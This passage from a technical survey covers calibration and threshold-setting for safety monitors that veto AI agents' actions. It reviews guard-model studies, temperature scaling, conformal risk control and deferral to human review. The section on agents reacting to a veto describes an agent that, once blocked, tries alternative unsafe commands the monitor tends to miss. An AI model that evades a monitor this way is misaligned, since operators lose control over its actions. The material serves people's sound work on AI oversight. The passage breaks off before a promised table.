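A monitor can rank actions well even if its probabilities are wrong. The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe action gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting as half. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

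The table shows three invented monitors on a test with 100 unsafe and 100 safe actions.

| Score for every unsafe action | Score for every safe action | Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.5 | 0% |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 50% | 1 | 40% |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 100% | 1 | 40% |

The monitor that scores every action 0.50 is perfectly calibrated but useless, because its scores don't distinguish safe actions from unsafe ones. The monitor that scores unsafe actions 0.30 and safe ones 0.10 misses every unsafe action at a threshold of 0.5 but makes no errors at a threshold of 0.2. The last monitor is always right but has the same poor expected calibration error (ECE) as the previous one, because its confidence is only 0.60.

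Real models can also do better on one of these properties and worse on the other, though the contrast is less sharp. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu tested six general-purpose language models on about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks, half of them harmful. OLMo-2-7B was better calibrated than Gemma-2-9B, with an ECE of 12.7% compared with 16.8%, but Gemma's confidence predicted its errors better. When Hu set aside the half of the items with the lowest confidence, the error rate fell from 17% on all items to 8% on the rest for Gemma, but only from 32% to 25% for OLMo.

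### Confident errors on rare actions

The ECE averages over all verdicts, so a monitor can have a low ECE and still be confidently wrong about every unsafe action. If 0.2% of actions are unsafe, a monitor that allows every action with a confidence of 0.99 has an ECE of only 0.8%.

Hu therefore also computed ECE separately for harmful and benign items. OLMo had an ECE of 31.0% on harmful items and 6.3% on benign ones, and it missed 54% of the harmful items. Llama-3.1-8B had the opposite problem, with 3.0% on harmful items and 73.0% on benign ones, because it flagged 85% of benign content. These figures show where a model's confident errors fall, but they don't measure calibration alone. Even a perfectly calibrated monitor has a gap between confidence and accuracy within each class. For example, a fifth of the actions it gives a 0.20 probability of being unsafe are in fact unsafe, and at a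 threshold of 0.5 it classifies all of them as safe.

Calibration also depends on the base rate. Suppose a monitor is calibrated on a benchmark with a base rate $\pi$, and label shift changes the base rate to $\pi'$ in use. By Bayes' rule, the correct probability $s'$ for an action with score $s$ satisfies

$$\frac{s'}{1-s'} = \frac{s}{1-s}\cdot\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}.$$

If half the actions in a benchmark are unsafe but only 0.2% of real actions are, a score of 0.9 that is calibrated on the benchmark corresponds to about a 1.8% chance that a real action is unsafe. A low expected calibration error (ECE) on a balanced benchmark therefore doesn't show that the scores are accurate probabilities in real traffic. An operator can correct the scores for the difference in base rates, but only if they know the real base rate.

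### Measurements of guard models

The main calibration studies cover text and image moderation, not agents' actions, so they are indirect evidence about vetoes. An early broad study, *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024), measured nine guard models on twelve benchmarks. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% for user prompts, from WildGuard, and 11.4% for model responses, from MD-Judge. Several guards gave most of their verdicts with over 90% confidence.

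The averages hide large differences between datasets. WildGuard's ECE on prompts ranged from 4.4% to 33.8%, and the original Llama Guard's ranged from 9.0% to 68.1%. WildGuard's ECE also varied with the model that wrote the responses. On responses to adversarial prompts, it was 9.2% for those written by Qwen and 37.3% for those written by Koala.

The study's best-known result is that WildGuard reached an F1 of 92.8% on a set of adversarial prompts with an ECE of 34.9%. Liu, Huang and colleagues reasonably present this as a warning that a good classifier can have unreliable probabilities. If both figures describe the same predictions, though, overconfidence can't be the main cause. An F1 of 92.8% implies an error rate of at most about 13%, whatever the mix of safe and unsafe prompts, and overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the error rate because confidence never exceeds 1. Most of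 the ECE must therefore come from correct verdicts with low confidence.

More recent guards have done somewhat better. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, built LLaDA-Guard from a masked diffusion model, a language model that learns to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text. An ordinary guard predicts a label from the text. LLaDA-Guard hides some of the text and measures how well it can reconstruct the hidden tokens when the label is "unsafe" and when the label is "safe". If $x$ is the text under judgment, the score is

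$$s = \sigma\bigl(\log p(x \mid \text{unsafe}) - \log p(x \mid \text{safe})\bigr).$$

For example, if the two log-probabilities are −40 and −42, the difference is 2 and the score is 0.88. The formula assumes that half of all texts are unsafe, so an operator has to apply the base-rate correction above before using it on real traffic.

LLaDA-Guard's expected calibration error (ECE) averaged 8.75% over seven datasets, compared with 9.51% for Llama Guard 3, 10.91% for WildGuard and 13.84% for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard. It had the lowest ECE of the 13 guards on only one of the seven datasets. Its advantage over Llama Guard 3 is mainly in classification, where its average F1 was 84.9 compared with 78.1.

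Lek and colleagues also measured overconfident errors, the share of all examples that a guard gets wrong with a confidence above 90%. LLaDA-Guard made few of these errors, while Qwen3Guard made substantially more. This measure suits a veto better than the ECE does, because correct verdicts on other examples can't offset a confident mistake. But unsafe actions are rare, so the monitor that confidently allows everything would still have a rate of only 0.2%. The share of unsafe actions that the monitor allows with a confidence above 90% would be more useful for a veto.

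Negative log-likelihood (NLL) penalizes confident errors more heavily. It is the average of $-\ln p$ over all examples, where $p$ is the probability the monitor gave to the correct label. An example contributes 0.9 if that probability was 0.4, and 6.9 if it was 0.001. Llama Guard 4 had a slightly lower ECE than Qwen3Guard (12.7% versus 13.8%) but a much higher NLL (1.69 versus 0.48), which suggests that some of its errors were extremely confident.

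Small differences in ECE between papers mean little, because studies report different results for the same guard and benchmark, as they did for F1 scores on agent trajectories.

| Guard and benchmark | ECE, Liu, Huang and colleagues | ECE, Lek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 on ToxicChat | 14.5% | 7.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 on OpenAI Moderation | 13.9% | 7.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 on BeaverTails | 32.3% | 26.6% |
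| WildGuard on ToxicChat | 19.8% | 8.0% |
| WildGuard on OpenAI Moderation | 33.8% | 20.6% |
| WildGuard on BeaverTails | 23.2% | 12.7% |

The later figures are lower in every row, perhaps because the prompts, the data or the binning differ.

### Calibration on unseen datasets

Some commercial guards return a verdict without a score. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) trained separate models to estimate the probability that such a guard's verdict is right. These models receive only the text and the verdict. The researchers used 13 safety and security datasets, testing on each one in turn after training on the other 12.

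The estimators' best average expected calibration error (ECE) was 20.6%. This was better than the 30.7% from assuming that the most accurate of the three guards is always right, but the estimates are still too inaccurate to treat as probabilities. The estimators were better at ranking verdicts. AUROC, here the chance that a correct verdict gets a higher estimate than a wrong one, was between 0.73 and 0.78 for estimators based on Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, but only 0.55 for one weaker estimator. These results don't measure the guards' own scores.

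An estimator can be poorly calibrated on new data and still rank verdicts correctly by reliability. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.9 to one group of verdicts and 0.7 to another, and both probabilities match the guard's accuracy on the old data. On new data, the guard is right 70% of the time in the first group and 50% in the second. Both probabilities are now 20 points too high, but the first group is still more reliable. Faulkner and colleagues therefore recommend using the estimates to choose which verdicts to review, but not to calculate the guard's accuracy in production.

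### Where overconfidence comes from

The training loss partly explains why guard models can be overconfident. They are typically trained to minimize the negative log-likelihood of the correct label. Once a guard classifies a training example correctly, it can reduce the loss further by widening the gap between the logits for the correct and incorrect labels. A gap of 2.2 gives a loss of about 0.1, a gap of 4.6 gives 0.01, and a gap of 9.2 gives 0.0001. A large network that gets nearly all its training examples right can therefore keep lowering its loss by assigning the correct labels probabilities closer to 1. If it then misclassifies 10% of new examples, it will often assign the wrong labels similarly high probabilities.

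Labels can also make a monitor overconfident. The three people who labelled each example for Granite Guardian often disagreed, but training on a single "safe" or "unsafe" label favours a probability near 0 or 1 even where people were divided. This is an inference from how the loss works; these studies did not measure it.

Lek and colleagues argue that training on a single verdict token encourages shortcuts, because a guard can get the label right by reacting to one suspicious phrase. They showed several guards each prompt a tenth at a time, from left to right. The scores of ordinary guards often jumped from near 0 to near 1 when a phrase such as "credit card details" appeared, while LLaDA-Guard's rose more gradually. This fits their argument, but a jump is sometimes correct, since a single phrase can make a request harmful. They also tested the same network with an ordinary verdict token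 and found lower F1 scores. They did not report its ECE, so it is unclear how much of the better calibration comes from the method and how much from the underlying model.

Liu, Huang and colleagues found a similar sensitivity to single words. Llama Guard gave "safe" a probability of 75.5% when the input was just a space, but 18.2% when it was the single word "unsafe", although the word alone isn't harmful. They also tested three versions of Llama Guard on a blank response. Llama Guard 3 gave "safe" an average probability of 62.9% if the user's prompt was safe and 16.4% if it was unsafe. Its probability depended partly on the prompt, even though its task was to classify the response. A monitor with the same weakness might score a harmless action as dangerous because the user's request mentioned something alarming.

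Liu, Huang and colleagues see such results as a limitation of instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow written instructions. However, fine-tuning a model into a guard does not seem to make its calibration worse overall. Hu compared four guard models with the six general-purpose models on the same items. On benchmarks with no known overlap with the guards' training data, ECE averaged 13% for the guards and 20.5% for the general models. Across all seven benchmarks, the general models averaged 94% confidence and 74% accuracy. These models are small by current standards, so the figures may not apply to the strongest prompted judges.

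### Polarized scores from reasoning guards

Reasoning before the verdict can make the final probability nearly meaningless. If a guard has just written "this response gives instructions for causing harm", the next token will almost certainly be "unsafe", however doubtful the reasoning was. For an input $x$, the probability that takes this doubt into account is an average over all the chains of reasoning $c$ that the model might have written:

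$$P(\text{unsafe} \mid x) = \sum_c P(c \mid x)\,P(\text{unsafe} \mid x, c).$$

The probability of the verdict token is only the last factor, for the one chain that the model happened to write.

Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, compared a reasoning guard with ResponseGuard, which gives a score in a single pass without generating any text. Both judge text and images. ResponseGuard had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.3%. The reasoning guard put 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1, and its recall fell to about a tenth of its previous level when Na limited the false positive rate to 1%.

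Tied scores can cause such a loss. Suppose a guard gives a score of 1 to 80% of unsafe responses and 10% of safe ones, and 0 to all the others. Every threshold between 0 and 1 gives a false positive rate of 10%. The operator could lower that rate to 1% only by blocking a random tenth of the responses that score 1, which would cut recall from 80% to 8%. With graded scores, the operator could raise the threshold and still block the clearest cases.

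Averaging over several chains would not solve this for most texts, because the verdict barely depends on the chain. When Na generated the reasoning again, the verdict changed for only 2.5% of texts and 7.8% of images. If a guard reaches "unsafe" in a share $q$ of its chains, two random chains disagree with probability $2q(1-q)$, which is at least 32% when $q$ is between 0.2 and 0.8. Since the average disagreement for texts is 2.5%, at most about 8% of them can fall in this range. For the rest, averaging would still give a score close to 0 or 1.

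Na concludes that the guard's verdict is largely fixed before it writes the reasoning. The resampling result supports this for one guard on one family of benchmarks. The comparison with ResponseGuard is weaker evidence about reasoning because the two guards have different base models and training objectives.

At least one reasoning model is better calibrated. Hu tested a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to reason and measured its confidence after the reasoning. Its ECE was 10.9%, compared with 36.8% for the ordinary version. It was also much more accurate (81.5% versus 53.6%), which explains at least part of the improvement, because high confidence produces less calibration error when a model is usually right. Hu ran this model only once.

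### What temperature scaling can correct

Developers can reduce overconfidence without retraining a monitor. Temperature scaling divides both logits by the same positive number $T$ before the softmax. If $z_u$ and $z_s$ are the logits for "unsafe" and "safe", the new score is

$$s_T = \sigma\!\left(\frac{z_u - z_s}{T}\right).$$

A logit gap of 4.6 gives an original score of 0.99. Dividing the gap by $T = 3$ reduces it to about 1.53 and the score to 0.82. Developers choose the $T$ that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood (NLL) on labelled examples not used in training. If the chosen $T$ is above 1, the monitor was overconfident.

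For the six general-purpose models, Hu found that the best temperatures were between 2.7 and 9.0. Temperature scaling reduced their expected calibration error (ECE) by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. ResponseGuard needed less correction, and scaling with a single temperature lowered its ECE from 4.3% to 1.5%.

Dividing every gap by the same positive number leaves the actions in the same order, so the AUROC does not change. A dangerous command that scored below a harmless one still does, and tied actions stay tied. At a threshold of 0.5 the verdicts also stay the same, because each gap keeps its sign. At other thresholds they can change. For example, an action with a gap of −4.6 has a score of 0.01, which is below a threshold of 0.1, so the monitor allows it. With $T = 3$ the score rises to 0.18 and the monitor blocks the action. An operator who rescales the scores therefore has to reconsider the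 threshold.

Temperature scaling also needs labelled data similar to the monitor's inputs in use. Hu fitted each temperature on half of the items and tested it on the other half, so the fitting and test data came from the same benchmarks. Liu, Huang and colleagues fitted theirs on one small benchmark, XSTest, and applied them to the others, with much less benefit than in Hu's study. WildGuard's average ECE on prompts fell from 14.4% to 14.0%, Llama Guard 3's stayed at 16.1%, and MD-Judge's on responses rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. The two studies tested different models, so the choice of fitting data may not explain the whole difference.

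Suitable labels for an agent monitor would have to cover unsafe actions like those the agent actually attempts, and these are rare. Temperature scaling also applies the same $T$ to every kind of action, so no value of $T$ can correct both overconfidence about force-pushes and underconfidence about file reads.

### Calibration without labels

Contextual calibration needs no labels because it measures a model's bias on an input without content. Llama Guard, for example, assigned a blank prompt probabilities of 75.5% for "safe" and 24.5% for "unsafe". The method divides each later probability by the corresponding blank-prompt probability, then rescales the results so they sum to 1. If Llama Guard gives a new prompt 60% for "safe" and 40% for "unsafe", dividing gives 0.79 and 1.63. Rescaling then gives 33% and 67%, which changes the verdict from "safe" to "unsafe".

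The method adds the same constant, here about 1.1, to every logit gap. Like temperature scaling, it preserves the ranking of the scores, but it moves them all in one direction instead of drawing them toward 0.5.

Contextual calibration lowered the average ECE on prompts by between 0.2 and 2.9 percentage points for five of the six guards that Liu, Huang and colleagues tested, but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%. WildGuard gave a blank prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the correction added about 5.3 to the log-odds of "unsafe" for every prompt and pushed many prompts toward that label. This reduced WildGuard's ECE from 6.3% to 0.1% on a set of harmful requests, but raised it from 33.8% to 58.7% on the OpenAI Moderation set. A strong preference for "safe" on a blank input may be reasonable, since an empty message is harmless. On responses, contextual calibration raised the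 ECE of most guards, and MD-Judge's rose from 11.4% to 33.3%.

A related method, batch calibration, estimates the bias from the average probabilities over many unlabelled inputs. It raised the average ECE on prompts for all six guards. Liu, Huang and colleagues suspect the mix of safe and unsafe examples is responsible. If nearly all inputs in a batch are safe, a high average probability of "safe" is correct, and treating it as bias and removing it creates errors. Agent traffic, where unsafe actions are rare, would be especially prone to this problem.

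### Probabilities from tokens and confidence in words

A prompted judge can also output a confidence score with its verdict. Hu prompted each general-purpose model for a verdict and a confidence score from 1 to 10, and compared that score with the probability of the verdict token. The confidence score had a lower ECE for all six models. For Qwen2.5-7B, its ECE was 8.6%, compared with 19.5% for the token probability. But for all six models, the token probability was better at ranking correct verdicts above wrong ones.

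When a monitor rates its confidence on a ten-step scale, many verdicts get the same score, which makes it harder to rank them by how likely they are to be right. The expected calibration error (ECE) can still be low. For example, a monitor that always reports a confidence of 8 out of 10 and is right 80% of the time has an ECE of zero, but its scores don't help identify which verdicts are wrong.

An operator with labelled examples can use temperature scaling to improve the calibration of token probabilities without changing their ranking. Applying Hu's reduction factors to the original figures gives Qwen2.5-7B an ECE of about 4% after scaling, less than half the ECE of its stated confidence. By the same calculation, the scaled probabilities are at least as well calibrated as the stated confidence for all six models. But some providers don't disclose token probabilities. For OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini,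 Hu could record only the verdict and the stated confidence.

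## Where should the veto threshold lie, and can an error rate be guaranteed?

The best threshold depends on what each kind of error costs. Let $c$ be the cost of blocking a safe action and $h$ the cost of allowing an unsafe one, and assume that correct decisions cost nothing. If an action is unsafe with probability $p$, blocking it costs $c(1-p)$ on average and allowing it costs $hp$. Blocking is cheaper when $hp > c(1-p)$, which rearranges to

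$$p > \frac{c}{c+h}.$$

If both errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. Blocking the force-push that scored 0.20 is the better choice if losing colleagues' work would be more than four times as bad as a needless interruption. If losing the work would be 99 times as bad, the threshold is 0.01.

Mistakes do more harm with some actions than with others, so a single veto threshold is a compromise. Deleting rows from a production database does far more harm than overwriting a scratch file, so an operator can set a lower threshold for the deletion.

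### Errors in small probabilities

With a threshold of 0.01, the outcome depends on whether the monitor can distinguish a 0.5% risk from a 5% risk. Suppose it gives 1,000 actions a score of 0.005 and therefore allows them. If the scores are right, 5 of the actions are unsafe, so allowing all 1,000 produces a loss of 5 × 99c = 495c, while blocking them would produce a loss of 995c. But if 5% of the actions are unsafe, the loss from allowing them is 50 × 99c = 4,950c, and the loss from blocking them would be 950c.

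This error has little effect on measures of average calibration. The monitor assigns these actions a 99.5% probability of being safe, and 95% of them are safe, a gap of only 4.5 percentage points. A much larger error at other scores may not change any decisions. If actions scored 0.60 are unsafe 90% of the time, the monitor would block them whether they scored 0.60 or 0.90.

The threshold also has to apply to the probability that an action is unsafe in real traffic, so scores calibrated on a balanced benchmark need the base-rate correction first. If only 0.1% of real actions are unsafe, an operator who applied the threshold of 0.01 to uncorrected scores would block actions with a real risk as low as about 1 in 100,000.

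### Should the monitor know the costs?

A prompted judge can take the costs as input and return both a probability and a decision. In *When Policies Change Probabilities*, Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) tested this design on code review, where a model accepts or rejects a patch (a proposed change to a program). For each of 360 issues in Python repositories, they selected one patch that had passed an automated test suite and one that had failed it. The reviewers were DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Grok-4.3, Mistral-medium-3.5 and GPT-5.5 in Codex.

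Each reviewer judged 400 of the patches under two policies. One prompt weighted accepting a bad patch and rejecting a good one equally. The other weighted accepting a bad patch ten times as heavily and stated the resulting threshold for rejection, a failure probability of about 0.091. The patch and the evidence were the same in both, so the reviewer's estimate of the probability of failure should not have changed, but it moved by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points on average, depending on the reviewer.

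Part of this movement was ordinary variation, because the reviewers also changed their answers when the prompt stayed the same. Beyond that variation, the new policy moved three reviewers' probabilities by 3.8 to 6.8 points. It moved DeepSeek's by 2.0 points, which could be chance. Mistral sometimes gave the threshold itself as its estimate. In one set of 80 cases where a second model had found no problem, Mistral did this 37 times.

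Under the high-penalty policy, the reviewers' decisions were worse than rejecting every patch without review. If rejecting a good patch carries a penalty of 1 and accepting a bad one carries a penalty of 10, rejecting everything gives a penalty of 1 per issue, while the reviewers' decisions gave between 1.37 and 3.74. When the researchers' code applied the same threshold to the probabilities from the equal-penalty prompt, the penalty fell to between 1.00 and 1.13. This is good evidence for asking a judge only about risk and applying the penalties in ordinary software.

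Even with the two steps separated, the reviewers were not useful at this threshold, because the code accepted at most 2.25% of the patches. Another version, which asked the reviewers only about risk and combined their answers with a second model's score, accepted none.

That result partly reflects the test set, where half the patches are bad by design. Lowering the risk that a patch is bad from 50% to 9.1% requires evidence that favours "good" by ten to one. In agent traffic with a base rate of 0.1% and a threshold of 0.01, the evidence has to favour "unsafe" by about ten to one to justify a block. A monitor too weak to provide such evidence should therefore reject every patch in the test set and allow every action in the agent traffic.

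### How many blocks are correct?

A hypothetical monitor judges 100,000 actions in a day, 100 of which are unsafe. It has a false negative rate of 17% and a false positive rate of 0.4%, the rates Anthropic reported for Claude Code's auto mode.

| | Unsafe actions | Safe actions |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 83 | about 400 |
| Allowed | 17 | about 99,500 |

Only 83 of about 483 blocks are correct, or 17%, which equals the false negative rate only by coincidence. The monitor prevents 83 harms but causes 400 needless interruptions, so it is still worth having if a missed harm is more than about five times as bad as a false block. With $h = 99c$, the total loss from the day's errors is about 2,100c, compared with 9,900c without a monitor.

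The 17% figure is an average over all blocked actions, so it doesn't show whether the threshold is in the right place. A small change in the threshold affects only the actions close to it. At the best threshold for $h = 99c$, just 1 in 100 of the least suspicious blocked actions would be unsafe.

### Errors add up over a task

A false positive rate of 0.4% sounds negligible to someone who thinks of one action at a time. If an agent takes 200 safe actions during a task and the monitor's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block is

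$$1 - 0.996^{200} \approx 55\%.$$

The errors are unlikely to be independent. A monitor that misclassifies a company's deployment script may block it every time it appears. The average of 0.8 false blocks per task could therefore consist of eight blocks in a tenth of the tasks and none in the rest. Fewer users would notice a problem, but those who did might be unable to finish their work.

The chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the individual chances, here 80%. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), which develops guarantees for agents that use tools, notes that this bound holds even if the errors are not independent, whereas the exact product formula requires independence.

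Whether a retry helps also depends on how correlated the monitor's errors are. If they are independent, a safe action that the monitor wrongly blocked will almost certainly pass on a second attempt. But if the monitor blocked the action because it misinterpreted the user's instructions, it will probably block it again. Claude Code's auto mode stops the agent after three denials in a row, so a repeated error can end a legitimate task.

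Correlation makes retries of the same unsafe command less likely to succeed, because the monitor tends to block each one. But if the agent switches to a kind of unsafe action the monitor consistently misses, every later action of that kind may also pass.

An operator could add a second monitor and block an action if either one objects. Let $m$ be the false negative rate of each monitor and $\rho$ the correlation between their misses. The chance that both miss an unsafe action is

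$$m^2 + \rho\,m(1-m).$$

With $m = 17\%$, the chance that both monitors miss an unsafe action is 2.9% if their misses are independent, 9.9% if the correlation is 0.5 and 17% if it is 1. Two monitors built on similar models with similar training data are likely to miss many of the same unsafe actions. In the worst case, the second monitor catches nothing new but still adds interruptions. If the two monitors' false blocks are independent, adding the second raises the chance of at least one false block in 200 safe actions from 55% to 80%.

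### What a test can guarantee

After fixing the threshold, an operator can test the monitor on $n$ unsafe actions and count the misses. If the test actions are drawn independently from the same source as the unsafe actions the monitor will face in use, the count follows a binomial distribution. An exact binomial interval excludes only the false negative rates that would make the observed count too improbable. For 17 misses in 100 unsafe actions, the 95% interval runs from about 10% to 26%.

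If a monitor misses nothing, its false negative rate may still be above zero. A monitor with a false negative rate of $p$ catches all $n$ actions with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives an upper limit with 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By the rule of three, zero misses in 300 unsafe actions show that the false negative rate is at most about 1%. A single miss raises the limit to about 1.6%. Hoeffding's inequality, which works for any error rate but is less precise for small ones, gives a limit of about 7% even with no misses.

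To establish that a monitor misses at most 0.1% of unsafe actions, an operator would have to test it on about 3,000 of them and see it catch every one. If 0.1% of real actions are unsafe, the operator would have to label about three million to find that many. Synthetic examples are easier to obtain, but then the guarantee covers only actions from the same generator.

Checking a sample of allowed actions is easier but much less informative. In the hypothetical day above, the monitor allows about 99,500 actions, including 17 unsafe ones. A random sample of 1,000 would contain no unsafe action about 84% of the time. By the rule of three, the operator could then conclude only that at most 0.3% of the allowed actions are unsafe. That could mean almost 300 misses, three times the number of unsafe actions that day, so the sample wouldn't rule out a monitor that misses every unsafe action.

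### Conformal risk control

If an operator chooses and tests a threshold on the same unsafe actions, the ordinary interval is unreliable, since the threshold may fit those actions by luck. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives a method that allows for this and can be applied to a veto.

1. Collect $n$ labelled unsafe actions that played no part in training, and record the monitor's score for each.
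2. Choose the highest acceptable false negative rate, $\alpha$.
3. For each possible threshold $t$, count the number $m(t)$ of these actions that score below $t$, which the monitor would miss.
4. Use the highest threshold for which

$$\frac{m(t)+1}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

With 100 unsafe actions and $\alpha = 5\%$, the rule allows four misses, so the operator blocks every action that scores at least as high as the fifth-lowest of the 100.

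The method assumes that the 100 calibration actions and the next unsafe action are exchangeable, which means that every order of the 101 actions is equally probable. The next action's score is therefore equally likely to have any rank among the 101 scores. The monitor misses the action only if its score is among the five lowest, which has a probability of 5/101, or 4.95%. This holds even if the scores aren't calibrated probabilities or the monitor is inaccurate.

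A poor monitor can satisfy the guarantee by blocking nearly everything, because the guarantee doesn't limit the false positive rate. The method also requires a loss that never increases as the monitor becomes stricter. The number of misses meets this requirement, but a loss that also counts false blocks doesn't, because a stricter monitor makes more of them. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the method may fail almost completely when the loss can rise as well as fall.

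The number of labelled unsafe actions limits how low a false negative rate an operator can guarantee. Even with no misses, the left side of the rule is $1/(n+1)$, so 100 examples can't support a rate below about 1%, and a limit of 0.1% requires at least 999. *What Can Be Enforced?* notes that if the requirement is stricter than the sample can support, the only threshold that satisfies it is one that blocks everything.

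That is fewer than the 3,000 that the rule of three requires, because the conformal guarantee is weaker. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states that the guarantee averages over both the next action and the calibration data, so some calibration sets will produce a bad threshold. In the example with 100 actions, the threshold's actual false negative rate averages just under 5%, but it exceeds about 9% for one calibration set in twenty. An operator who wants 95% confidence that a particular threshold's false negative rate is at most 5% can set the threshold at the lowest score among 59 unsafe actions. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a study of when monitors that read a model's activations justify an alarm, traces this use of ranked scores and minimum sample sizes to the older field of Neyman-Pearson classification.

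The guarantee also averages over kinds of action. A monitor with a false negative rate of 5% might catch every dangerous deletion and miss half of the dangerous payments. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) addresses this by calibrating separately for different parts of a tool call, such as the account and the amount in a payment. Each group needs its own examples. If an operator divided 100 unsafe actions equally among ten groups, the monitor could not guarantee a false negative rate below 1/11, or about 9%, for any group without blocking everything.

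Calibrating on whole tasks can account for errors that accumulate across a task's actions. The operator treats each task as one example and counts it as an error if the monitor blocks any safe action in it. This allows errors within a task to depend on one another in any way, as long as the tasks are exchangeable. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* describes earlier work with a similar approach, which flags a model's output if the score at any step crosses a threshold.

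When exchangeability holds, the method keeps the average error rate within the chosen limit. Angelopoulos and colleagues used it to limit the share of tissue that an image model missed when outlining gut polyps. With 1,000 calibration images and a limit of 10%, the miss rate averaged 9.87% over 1,000 random divisions of the data into calibration and test sets. Dividing one dataset at random makes the two parts exchangeable, but the actions of an agent in use may not be exchangeable with the calibration data.

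### Agents that react to a veto

A veto changes which actions the monitor judges next. Suppose an operator calibrates the threshold on records of agents that worked without a monitor, and the monitor then misses 5 of 100 unsafe first attempts and blocks the other 95. In 40 of those 95 tasks, the agent tries a different unsafe command with the same effect. The monitor misses 10 of these commands because they are rarer in the calibration data. It has now missed 15 of 140 unsafe actions, or 11%, and harm has occurred in 15 tasks instead of 5.

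The threshold helped produce the new actions, so they are not exchangeable with those in the calibration records. The change can be favourable, as when an agent responds to a veto by choosing a safe route. The calibration records contain no vetoes, so they can't be used to predict whether favourable or unfavourable responses will be more common.

Exchangeability can fail for other reasons too. *What Can Be Enforced?* mentions changes in the state of a task as it proceeds. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) gives the example of updating the agent after calibration.

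A small change in the data weakens the guarantee by a limited amount. The total variation distance $d$ between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if each of the $n$ calibration actions differs from the next action by a distance $d$, the expected false negative rate is at most $\alpha + nd$. This bound allows for dependence between actions, but it is often uninformative. With $\alpha$ = 5%, 100 calibration actions and a distance of 0.01, it is 105%. If the next action is independent of the calibration data, the bound is $\alpha + d$, or 6% in this example, because changing the distribution can raise the miss rate of a fixed threshold by at most $d$. An operator cannot directly measure $d$ before seeing the new unsafe actions.

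If the change affects only the inputs, an operator can give more weight to calibration actions that resemble the new ones. For an action $x$, let $w(x)$ be its probability in the new data divided by its probability in the old data. Angelopoulos and colleagues then replace the rule with

$$\frac{\sum_i w(x_i)L_i(t) + w(x)}{\sum_i w(x_i) + w(x)} \le \alpha,$$

where $L_i(t)$ is 1 if the monitor would miss calibration action $i$ at threshold $t$, and 0 otherwise. If nothing in the calibration data resembles the new action, $w(x)$ is far larger than the other weights, the left side is close to 1 and the monitor has to block. That is a sensible default, but it would stop an agent from using any unfamiliar tool. The weights are also hard to find. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) reports that the difficulty of computing such quantities has held back the practical use of these methods, particularly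 for data with many dimensions, such as text.

Another approach looks for a threshold that remains valid after deployment changes the data. *Performative Risk Control* (2025) searches for the most permissive threshold that still meets the limit when measured on the data it helps to produce. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) studies guarantees at the point where further retraining no longer changes the system. A monitor's operator could imitate this by setting a cautious threshold, labelling what agents attempt under it, recalibrating, and repeating until the threshold settles. Each round would need new unsafe examples, and updating the agent could mean starting again.

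### Deferring uncertain cases

In selective classification, a monitor decides only the cases in which it is sufficiently confident and defers the rest. Let $r$ be the cost of a review, and assume for now that the reviewer is always right. Allowing an action is cheaper than a review if $hp < r$, and blocking it is cheaper if $c(1-p) < r$. The monitor should therefore defer when

$$\frac{r}{h} < p < 1 - \frac{r}{c}.$$

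If $h = 99c$ and the loss from a review is a fifth of the loss from a false block, the monitor should allow actions with a risk below 0.2%, block those above 80% and defer the rest to a person. The force-push with a score of 0.20 would be deferred. Without deferral, the monitor would have blocked everything above 1%, so a person would now review most of the actions it would have blocked.

Real reviewers make mistakes, especially when they see so many cases that they stop looking closely, as happened with Claude Code's permission requests. Deferring to them therefore works best when the monitor refers few cases, which requires scores that separate doubtful actions from clear ones.

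Conformal risk control can set the lower limit for deferral. The operator counts an error whenever the monitor allows an unsafe action without review, and lowering this limit never increases that count. *Taming Variability* (2025) uses the method to calibrate a gate that releases, withholds, regenerates or escalates a language model's output. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* mentions a similar system, CORA, which calibrates the boundary between executing and abstaining for agents that operate graphical interfaces.

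Faulkner and colleagues also used their estimators of guard correctness to measure how many cases deferral would leave to reviewers on unseen datasets. The three guards were wrong on 33% to 44% of the examples. If an operator accepted only the verdicts with the highest estimates and kept the error rate among them to 10%, the best estimators would let each guard decide 24% to 36% of cases, and reviewers would decide the rest. At an error rate of 15%, each guard would decide 38% to 52%.

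These results don't guarantee an error rate. The researchers set the cut-off points using the test data's labels, which an operator would not have for new data. The error rates also combine misses and false alarms, so they put no limit on the rate of misses.

### Do thresholds transfer to new data?

Pham and colleagues ran a more realistic test by choosing the threshold before seeing the new data. They trained UniGuard, their small guard model, with a calibration loss that penalizes any mismatch between its confidence in one version of a case and the probability it gives to the correct label in other versions of that case. The loss weights overconfidence twice as heavily as underconfidence. They then used familiar data to set a confidence threshold at which the guard would decide at least 80% of cases and defer the rest. They repeated the procedure for a version of UniGuard trained without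 the calibration loss.

The table shows coverage, which is the share of cases that the guard decided itself, and the F1 score on those cases.

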